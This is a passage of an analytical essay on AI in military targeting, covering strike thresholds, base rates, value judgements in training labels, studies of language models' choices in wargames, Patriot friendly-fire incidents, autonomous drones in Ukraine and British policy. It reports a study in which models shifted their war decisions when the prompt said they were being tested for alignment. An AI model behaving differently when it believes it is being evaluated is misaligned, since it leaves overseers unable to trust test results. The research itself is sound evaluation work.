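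The top right-hand box, where the goal is clear but the data are poor, is the most dangerous one for the people near the warehouse. The task looks ready for automation because "destroy rocket depots" is a clear goal. But if the force has few labelled images from towns like this one, the machine will mistake bakeries for depots and attack them. Once a family lives next door, the goal is no longer clear, and somebody has to notice that the case now belongs in the box where people have the advantage.

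Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to feed false data to machines, and to present "more controversial and morally fraught targets" to machines that are good at finding ordinary ones. For example, an armed group that has lost rockets in ten isolated sheds may put the rest under a school. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make wars longer and more contentious, while many other writers expect it to make them faster.

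Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory explains why judgement should become more valuable, but an army won't necessarily use more of it. A headquarters short of experienced officers may shorten its reviews instead. Goldfarb and Lindsay also warn that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war.

### A threshold puts a price on a mistake

The division looks cleanest when a machine reports one probability and a person decides whether it is high enough. Suppose the software gives a probability *p* that the warehouse is a depot. Destroying a real depot gains *B*, destroying anything else costs *C*, and holding fire counts as zero. The expected value of a strike is

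*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is above zero only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* at 1 and *C* at 9, an officer should strike only if the probability is above 0.90. If she raises *C* to 19, the threshold rises to 0.95. She should then no longer strike a warehouse with a probability of 0.92, although the machine's estimate of what is inside hasn't changed.

Conversely, anyone who sets a threshold *t* implies that a wrong strike is *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a correct one is good.

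| Threshold | Correct strikes needed to offset one wrong strike |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

If officers strike everything that scores above the software's default threshold of 0.80, the developer who set that default has decided how many destroyed depots make up for a destroyed home, though she may think of it as an engineering setting. The same reasoning applies to Lavender, which officers said was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. At that error rate, attacking everyone on the list is worthwhile only if the harm of killing the wrong man is less than nine times the benefit of killing the right one.

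Two complications make the threshold depend on the situation. Holding fire isn't free if rockets from a real depot will kill people tonight. If missing a real depot costs *M*, the threshold drops to *C* / (*B* + *M* + *C*), so with *M* at 2 the original 0.90 becomes 0.75. The family next door has the opposite effect. If the strike would do them harm worth *D* whatever the warehouse contains, the threshold becomes

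(*C* + *D*) / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* at 1, *C* at 9 and *D* at 0.5, the threshold is 0.95. Once *D* reaches *B*, the threshold reaches 1 and no probability is high enough. A better classifier can't help then, because the officer would have reason to refuse even if she were certain about the rockets. This resembles proportionality, although the legal test is whether the harm is excessive, which doesn't involve weighing the two sides exactly.

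### Why a good model can fall short of the threshold

An officer who has chosen a threshold of 0.90 needs to know whether the people or buildings the software flags meet it. She can't work this out from the software's accuracy in tests alone, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the software examines, as it did in the search for depots among 10,000 buildings.

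Imagine a city of 100,000 people, of whom 2 per cent are combatants. A model finds 90 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 combatants and 980 of the 98,000 other people. So 1,800 of the 2,780 people it flags are combatants, or about 65 per cent. In general, with a base rate *b*, a detection rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flagged people who are combatants is

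*sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)].

The model classifies 98,820 of the 100,000 people correctly, so a supplier could truthfully call it almost 99 per cent accurate. But more than a third of the people on its list are civilians, so an officer with a threshold of 0.90 could not attack someone just because they are on it. The model would meet her threshold only if it wrongly flagged no more than 200 civilians, or about one in 490.

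The result is very sensitive to the base rate, even when the model stays exactly the same:

| Combatants in the city | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Share of the list that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 180 | 998 | 15% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 800 | 96% |

Nobody has a reliable count of the combatants in a city at war. Developers often train a model on data with a much higher proportion of positive examples than real life, so that it has enough to learn from, and somebody must then correct its scores for the real proportion. If intelligence officers estimate that 2 per cent of the population are combatants when the true share is 1 per cent, they may believe that most of the people the model lists are combatants when most are not.

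DeWees and colleagues cite people's neglect of base rates as a reason to leave probabilities to machines. A machine with the right base rate will do this calculation better than an officer, but people can add a great deal to the third step by bringing in other evidence. Suppose an analyst checks each of the 2,780 flagged people against sources the model never used, and her check passes 90 per cent of the combatants and rejects 90 per cent of the others. The list then contains 1,620 combatants and 98 others, so it is 94 per cent correct. If she instead checks them against the phone records the model has already used, she may hardly improve the list. Under the proposal, a force would therefore lose some human work that it badly needs.

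### Judgements inside the labels and lists

The example assumed that 2,000 people were combatants, but that number depends on who counts as one. To train the model, somebody had to decide whether the label covers a man who cooks for an armed group, a local policeman, or someone who fought last year and went home. *Additional Protocol I* protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about what counts as taking a direct part. Deciding whom to label a combatant is partly a value judgement about whom it is acceptable to kill.

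Counting more people as combatants can also make a model look better. If the trainers count another 1,000 cooks and drivers as combatants, combatants rise from 2 to 3 per cent of the city's population. If the model detects them as well as it detects the others, the share of its list that is correct rises from 65 to about 74 per cent, because more of the people it flags now count as legitimate targets.

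Deciding which alternatives to list also takes judgement. The pilot in the example can attack from far away or from close in, but she can't decline to attack. DeWees and colleagues meant the example to be simple, and a real pilot would have that option. Still, the omission illustrates a weakness in the scheme, because a commander can use her points only to choose among the listed options. If the software doesn't offer "wait until the family goes out", no value she puts on the family will lead to that choice. Similarly, if its list of results leaves out the loss of a town's only bakery, she can't give that loss any weight.

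Their partial reply is that people would help to choose the machine's assumptions and starting points, and would correct estimates that come from unrepresentative data. Developers would also have to show that their lists of options and their probabilities don't favour "wanton destruction". These checks could catch a crude bias, but anyone who checks whether a list is fair is already using her own values rather than the commander's.

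### Whether lives have an exchange rate

DeWees and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth step puts a value on life. Plenty of people think life can't be valued this way, and on many moral views no gain is large enough to outweigh the duty not to kill the innocent. They also acknowledge that ethical theories disagree about whether to make such trade-offs at all, but putting carriers, pilots and bystanders on a single scale already assumes that the trade-offs are acceptable.

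If a force applies it to everything, it also conflicts with the law of war, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the military gain. If each civilian death subtracts a finite number of points, a big enough gain will eventually justify one. With an infinite penalty, the force could never fire, because the threshold *C* / (*B* + *C*) approaches 1 and no identification is completely certain.

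A better repair is for the machine to first discard every option that an absolute rule forbids, then use the points to rank the rest. This would work for the rule against deliberately attacking civilians, but not for proportionality, which is itself a comparison. A commander who approves a strike likely to kill two bystanders and refuses one likely to kill ten has weighed those deaths against something, even if she hasn't written it down. DeWees and colleagues argue that if she leaves the comparison unstated, a machine may hide what is being sacrificed. They would have her record, for example, that she accepts a 12 per cent chance that a subordinate will die because the target is worth it.

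A number that one commander wrote down after a bad night may later look like an official fact about what a life is worth. But software can still use such numbers even if people refuse to write any down.

### Commanders who do not know their own numbers

A commander who accepts the idea of an exchange rate may still not have one in mind. DeWees and colleagues answer that she can discover it by adjusting the points until they fit her preferences, and that developers should help by showing her realistic hypothetical choices.

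This procedure assumes that her answers are reasonably stable. In the same article, the three officers list changes in risk preference "based merely on how a choice is framed" among the well-known faults of human decisions. A commander might accept a strike described as sparing 90 of the 100 people in a street but refuse the same strike described as killing ten. The software would have to base her points on one answer or the other. It might also influence her. In Tossell and colleagues' experiment, cadets shifted towards whatever moral choice the assistant had last recommended.

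Her values also depend on circumstances that a fixed score leaves out. A fighter jet is worth more when only four remain, and a second carrier may matter less once the first has sunk and the enemy fleet has turned back. DeWees and colleagues want commanders to be able to change their inputs, but also say that a force can build the values into its systems beforehand so that they can act at machine speed. Goldfarb and Lindsay are more cautious. They think one judgement can cover many cases only where someone can define the conditions precisely. They compare the other cases to treating diabetes, where the right treatment varies so much between patients that a doctor has to decide each time.

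Modest evidence suggests that officials can put numbers on intangible benefits when they have time. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, described how the US State Department's narcotics bureau used forecasts to decide how much to invest in technology for destroying crops by hand in Colombia. The forecasts had the most influence when they contradicted the office's consensus and officials had a framework for quantifying those benefits. However, a strike can't be revised the following year as a budget can.

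### Language models recommend as well as predict

The theories of 2020 and 2021 concerned machines that classify and estimate. When a classifier returns 0.9 for the warehouse, the fourth step is clearly missing, and somebody has to supply it. A language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language, can supply that step too. Asked about the same warehouse, it can recommend that the force strike tonight with a small warhead, and give reasons.

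A language model that recommends a strike is still predicting in a technical sense, because it produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next. But its recommendation, like any ranking of targets, contains value judgements. The model acquires these from its training text and from later training in which developers reward some answers over others.

Researchers can estimate a model's implied values by changing the facts it is given and seeing how its answers change, much as one might infer a commander's points from her choices. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) did this with 20 recent models. Each played a national leader deciding whether to start a war to change another government's policy. The prompt described five factors as either low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims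 and economic cost. Each model rated its willingness to go to war from 0 to 100, ten times for each of the 32 combinations.

The average rating was about 21. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims had the largest effect on the other three. Chupilkin then repeated the test with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The average fell to about 7. Civilian victims now had the largest effect on 12 models, mainly because success and domestic support mattered less. Across the models as a group, there was no clear sign that civilian victims mattered more than before.

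Giving great weight to success isn't necessarily wrong, since a war that fails kills people for nothing. Nobody gave the same test to human leaders, and the words "low" and "high" are too vague to show how many lives a model would trade for a better chance of success. But the experiment shows that models apply trade-offs that no user chose, and that a sentence containing no information about the war can change those trade-offs. *The Prompt War* (2025) reported a similar result from an older experiment. It gave 640 invented interventions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and found that domestic support and the chance of victory had about twice the effect of harms such as civilian deaths.

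Models also differ. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models choose actions in 90 simulated conflicts. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These were ordinary public models, now well out of date, and a military would probably adapt any model it bought. But Drinkall's conclusion that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept should still apply to newer models. An official comparing prices and response times could make that choice without realizing it.

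### Models and experts in the same wargame

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' built-in values resemble those of experienced people. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the US president in an imaginary crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group, and the teams set the rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed militia members, and the teams planned a response to China's reaction. The researchers gave the same material to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and had each model simulate whole teams.

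GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. "About as often" means only that the test found no statistically significant difference, which is more likely with a few dozen teams than with thousands. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose to let the AI weapon do the targeting more often than the experts did, though all three models also chose more often to hold fire unless fired upon. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the teams did.

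That last finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to supply a model's values in words, and so is another part of the experiment. The researchers ran the models with and without the president's three priorities, which were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often. GPT-4 became less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire, and GPT-4o less likely to choose one of them. All three models took account of the same human values but traded them off differently. An order of priority doesn't specify how much risk of war is worth accepting to protect one sailor, so each model in effect set that amount itself.

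These models are several generations old. Newer ones write much better arguments, but they don't reliably choose as people do. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with business students in four simulated crises, including one over Greenland. The models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of decisions in the first round, and in 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about as often as the models' did in the second round. The students weren't experts, and disagreeing with them isn't a mistake, but a commander can't assume that a model will choose the action she would want, especially after the opening stage of a crisis.

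### The same question, a different answer

Evidence on nuclear decisions suggests that models' values aren't constant, which makes it harder for a commander to learn to correct for them where they differ from her own. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, with variations, and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the prompts. On 24 per cent, it chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in some runs and chose something milder in others.

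Models also answered differently depending on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. A change caused by the language of the question is harder to defend. They cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which reported the finding, gave the models the same nine rounds of history and asked only for the tenth move, so that language was the only difference.

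Time pressure may have a similar effect. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of its games with a deadline, in which it became much more willing to escalate. None of the models chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

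Payne concluded that the taboo on nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, whereas Jensen and colleagues found that every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of responses about escalation. The set-ups probably explain much of the difference. Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns and could lose, while Jensen's answered single questions that offered "no escalation" as an option. Neither study had human players for comparison. People are inconsistent too, and five officers given the warehouse file might disagree, so a model's inconsistency doesn't prove that it is worse than they are. But a force can't claim that a person has set the values if the model's answer changes when someone asks the same question again.

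A force could try to restore the division between prediction and values by asking a language model only for alternatives, results and probabilities, and never for what to do. A separate program would combine these with the commander's points. The model would then make no explicit recommendation, and the commander could see which of her numbers had determined the choice. But the model would still determine which alternatives were mentioned and how they were described, so people would have to check those too, with the same time and raw material that any other review of a target requires.

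The force could also run a test like Chupilkin's on a model before buying it and show the commander the results beside her own values. If the model gave civilian deaths half the weight she did, she would at least know to distrust its ranking of the warehouse. But the models he tested weighed the same facts differently once the prompt mentioned a test, so the results might not show her the values the model would use in a war.

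## Can people judge in advance and let a weapon act later?

If a commander can decide how much each result is worth before a target appears, she might be able to make the whole decision beforehand. Suppose an armed group fires rockets from an orchard outside the town. She orders a drone to search the orchard for thirty minutes and attack any rocket launcher it finds, unless a civilian vehicle is in view. Supporters of such weapons say that she has already made the judgement and the drone only carries it out.

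### Approving a description

Some time always passes between a decision to fire and its effect. A cruise missile may fly for an hour, yet nobody says that the officer who launched it failed to judge. The drone is different because the commander has approved a description instead of choosing a particular launcher, and anything in the orchard that fits that description during the half-hour is a target.

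Her judgement carries over to an attack only if the description covers nothing she would have refused to attack, the drone recognises it correctly, and the circumstances she relied on still hold when it fires. All three conditions could be met in the orchard. She could also have spent a morning working on the order with a lawyer and recent photographs, giving it far more thought than an officer can give a target in twenty seconds at a screen.

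A description is harder to check when a machine has learned it from examples. The drone could mistake a lorry carrying irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher, just as the depot classifier could flag a bakery. The British campaign group Article 36 says in *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* that people need to understand what will trigger such a weapon, including what could trigger it by mistake.

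### How automated air defence works

For decades, armed forces have relied on advance judgement to stop missiles. The American Patriot system, which entered service in 1984, tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires interceptors at those it classes as threats. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

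John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, thinks automatic mode is sometimes appropriate. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part directly. People make their judgements earlier, when engineers program the criteria for a threat and when a crew switches to automatic mode.

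The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed that instruction after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

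During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. This is good evidence that judging in advance can work. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

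### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began descending towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

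They could check very little in that minute. They sent a coded query to the aircraft's identification system, which should have replied to show that the aircraft was friendly, and got no answer. The system had probably lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. They fired on the aircraft and killed both airmen.

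The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria were much too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than just the ones Iraq was known to have. The board also named as factors the rules for firing, the planning of flight routes and the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within their rules.

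Accounts of the timing differ. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. They may be measuring different intervals. On either account, the crew had little chance to correct a description that other people had written long before.

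After this, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director, wanting only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

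In Hawley's account, the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Commanders had added a step to give a person the final decision, but the person taking that step did not realise it was the decision to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the shot. Hawley thought this unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible, according to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

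Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the campaign, so the two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one for every 20,500 flights. But Patriot units fired at only nine real missiles, so 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against their own side. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and nothing else had changed, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition "ruled the skies", so almost any aircraft there had to be friendly.

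Tests before the war had shown that the system misclassified objects, but this information didn't reach the Army crews' training, according to Hawley's 2007 report. To judge in advance, people need to learn where the machine fails before they switch it on, because they may not have time afterwards.

Requiring outside approval for every shot wasn't satisfactory either. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Its controllers would often have been too slow to approve a shot at a ballistic missile, so the new rule made Patriot nearly useless for its main task. No more missiles came during the campaign, which Hawley attributes to luck.

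### How long a judgement lasts

The Tornado was destroyed because the description was wrong from the start. A commander's judgement can also be sound at first but go out of date, for instance when a family drives into the orchard to pick fruit.

A simple model shows how time matters. Suppose that relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that none has happened after *t* hours, so that the judgement still holds, is

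*e*^(−*λt*).

At a rate of 0.1 changes an hour, or one every ten hours on average, the judgement has a 95 per cent chance of still holding after half an hour and a 45 per cent chance after eight hours. The rates in this table are invented for illustration.

| Time since the judgement | Open sea (0.01 changes an hour) | Orchard (0.1 an hour) | Busy town (1 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |
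| 30 minutes | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 8 hours | 92% | 45% | Under 0.1% |

A commander who wants to be 95 per cent sure that nothing relevant has changed could leave the drone searching for about five hours at sea, half an hour in the orchard and three minutes in the town.

Searching a larger area has the same effect as searching for longer. If changes occur at a rate *λ* in each square kilometre and the drone searches *A* square kilometres for time *t*, the judgement still holds with probability *e*^(−*λAt*). At 0.1 changes an hour per square kilometre, that probability is 82 per cent whether the drone searches four square kilometres for half an hour or one square kilometre for two hours.

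Real changes happen at an uneven rate. Children leave school at the same time every day, so an officer who knows the timetable can predict this better than the formula. An evacuation can put a thousand people on an empty road in an hour. Nobody has measured the rate on a real battlefield, so the model can only show why a limit that is safe in one place may be reckless in another.

Clutter also causes harm when nothing changes, because a drone makes more false matches as it passes more things, as in the search for depots. At a false-match rate of 1 per cent, 20 ordinary vehicles on a desert road will probably produce no false matches, but 2,000 in a town will produce about 20. The Patriot system had this problem in the air over Iraq.

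### Drones that finish an attack without a pilot

In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many drones lose contact with their pilots before reaching a target. The usual remedy is last-mile autonomy, in which a pilot finds and marks a target, and the drone's software tracks it and steers for the final seconds, even if the link fails. Both sides now do this routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

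Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In tests that month, drones had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. When the drone hits, the pilot's judgement is hardly older than an artillery officer's when a shell lands, and the pilot has seen the vehicle.

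It is less clear whether Ukrainian drones also choose their own targets. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* says the Ukrainian-made Saker Scout seeks and strikes 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control. Neither article says how often this happens or whether a person usually confirms the target first. The Ukrainian ministry says that a human makes the decision to use the technology, but that could mean choosing a vehicle or only switching on the software. The available evidence shows that Ukrainian drones often finish attacks that people began, and that at least one model can reportedly choose its own targets.

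In the best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target, Russian operators sent about six drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front, on 6 July 2026. The drones had no radio link to their operators. Investigators recovered small computers from the wreckage and read their unencrypted code, which specified what the drones should attack. One drone had probably picked out the station's propane tanks, but it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, killing three civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays the New York Times.

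This account depends on Ukrainian officials and specialists, although the missing antennas and the readable code are physical evidence. People had chosen the petrol station and the kind of object to hit beforehand, and the software chose only among the objects there. The three people died because the drone missed, which a piloted drone could also have done. But a pilot with a working link might have steered round the building or called off the attack on seeing people sheltering beside it. The operators had judged in advance that an attack on a petrol station in a city was acceptable, and nobody could revise that judgement once the drones were on their way.

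An incident in Latvia suggests another way advance judgement can fail. On 7 May, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit a Latvian one. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed a theory that jamming disrupted the drones and they locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If so, the commander may have described the target well, but a limit on area doesn't work when a drone can't determine its position correctly.

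### The British debate

Britain's 2022 policy of "context-appropriate human involvement" came under pressure in 2026. In February, the government began reviewing the rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems. In May, Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to take the human out when required, "because our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". Some officials wanted to make human involvement optional.

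Carns insisted that his view was consistent with existing policy, and he may have been right. The policy doesn't say that a person must choose each target, and a minister could argue that fixing the area and type of target counts as "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no weapons operating without such involvement and did not intend to develop any. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls the phrase "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Article 36 had complained that the 2022 policy does not mention control over how long a weapon operates and over what area, the limits that would make advance judgement meaningful.

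Britain's formal position has not changed under its new prime minister. The new government obtained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training military AI, and a defence investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). MiGFlug's *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* claims that under the plan some weapons will decide on targets without a person authorising each strike, but it is a company's blog post and weak evidence of a new policy. Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, has since told Parliament that there must be human involvement when weapons detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. He kept the words "context-appropriate", which leaves open whether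 advance judgement is enough.

### When speed decides the outcome

An enemy that does without human approval gains an advantage only where waiting for a person would lose the fight. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who set up Project Maven, set the same limit for the United States in 2016. ZDNet's *UK bans fully autonomous weapons after Elon Musk letter* quotes him as saying that the country would delegate decisions to machines only in "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare.

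Carns's argument looks quite different depending on the kind of attack. The times here are rough illustrations.

| Situation | Time available | What a force gains by not waiting for a person |
|---|---|---|
| A missile is approaching a ship | Seconds to a minute | The ship may survive |
| Jamming cuts a drone's link near a target that the pilot marked | Seconds | The attack that the pilot ordered can succeed |
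| A rocket crew is about to drive away | Minutes | A strike that a slow review might miss |
| A depot has stood in the same place for years | Days | More strikes per day |

In the first situation, the argument is very strong. If an enemy sends a hundred drones that attack without waiting for anyone's approval, a defender who must approve each shot may be killed before she finishes. But the best answer is a faster defence against drones, which targets machines. An enemy's fast attack drones don't justify Britain letting its own drones pick targets in a town. The law of war also binds each side whatever the other does.

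A jammed drone has to act without a link, which is a separate problem from speed. The pilot can solve it by marking the target before the link fails, provided the drone can get close enough to see the target. If jamming starts much further out, the force must either rely on a judgement made earlier and in broader terms, or not attack. This is the hardest case for people who want a person to choose every target, because the attack they give up might have stopped a tank.

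For the depot, speed only raises output. The British Army's ASGARD targeting system is a mixed case. Its supporters stress the need for fast decisions, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, and some of its targets will be moving vehicles. But one of its attack drones is meant to strike enemy infrastructure at longer range, and infrastructure doesn't move. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* quotes a newspaper report that the system could technically run without human oversight, although for now it keeps a person in the loop.

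Output can also decide a war, and much of Carns's case rests on numbers. He said that 12,000 drones were in the air in 24 hours during one recent battle, according to UK Defence Journal's *Carns warns NATO must rewire for drone war at Riga summit*. If each flight took half an hour of a pilot's time, a force would need 750 pilots on eight-hour shifts. If software flew the drones and a person spent one minute confirming each target, it would need 25 people, or more if many targets needed a longer look. So most of the labour a force could save is in flying the drones, and where the radio link works, it can save that labour and still have a person decide on each target.

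### Limits that keep a judgement valid

Treaty proposals contain several limits on autonomous weapons, and commanders could also impose these in their orders. The limits protect against different failures, as the cases from Iraq and Ukraine show.

| Limit | How it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Attack objects, not people | A launcher does not become wounded or surrender | A Patriot computer classed an aircraft as a missile, and civilians may be near an object |
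| Keep the area small and the time short | Fewer things can change or match by mistake | Jamming may lead a drone outside its area |
| Use the weapon only where there are no civilians | Recognition errors are much less likely to kill civilians | People can arrive later, and friendly forces may already be there |
| Keep the ability to recall it | A person can act on new information | Jamming may cut the link, or nobody may notice the error |

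A weapon limited to attacking objects may still have to recognise a surrender, because a tank's crew can give up. The limit wouldn't have helped much at Zaporizhzhia, because the propane tanks there were objects. The Saker Scout's reported list of targets includes infantry, which would break this limit.

Keeping weapons away from civilians would do the most to protect them. It would have ruled out the attack on the petrol station, but would still allow most defence of ships at sea. Somebody would still have to establish that an area is empty of civilians and will stay empty. This limit may also forbid an army under attack in a city from using the weapon where its soldiers most want it.

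A tight limit on one aspect of a weapon's use can partly make up for a loose limit on another. A missile that nobody can recall may be acceptable over open water for ten minutes. A drone that searches an orchard for eight hours needs a person to keep checking the scene. If she checks every ten minutes and can call the drone off, it never acts on a judgement more than ten minutes old. If the scene changes an average of 0.1 times an hour, the probability that her judgement still holds is at least 98 per cent. But she would have to make 48 checks in eight hours, which would take 48 minutes for a single drone even if each check lasted only a minute. A force that wanted drones to save labour may be tempted to drop the checks.

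The commander also has to decide what the drone should do if it loses contact. If it turns back, an enemy can protect his launchers by jamming the link. If it carries on, jamming won't stop the attack, but the commander can't call it off. She could order the drone to carry on over an empty orchard but turn back near the town, provided it can still determine its position.

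## Which designs and working practices keep human review effective?

The doubts about human approval that Oliverio reported came from witnesses at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, on 16 September 2026. The witnesses were from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Nobody testified for the Pentagon or for a company that sells the software. Many people have proposed ways to make human approval more effective, but hardly anyone has tested them on real targeting staff.

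A good measure should make a reviewer reject wrong targets more often without making her reject many right ones. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. An officer who rejects every tenth file unread will stop about 2 wrong strikes and 98 right ones, or 49 right ones for each wrong one. A measure that does no better than this has made her more hesitant without helping her tell wrong targets from right ones. Some mistaken rejections also matter more than others. Sending a file back for a fresh image delays a strike by a day if the target is a depot that has stood in the same place for years, but if the target is a rocket crew about to drive away, the force may lose it.

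### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such functions on people using AI advice. They suspected that people seldom examine each recommendation, and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence.

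The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, or had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI.

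| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly despite bad advice. But even with cognitive forcing, people who saw the bad advice did much worse on those questions than people who had not seen it.

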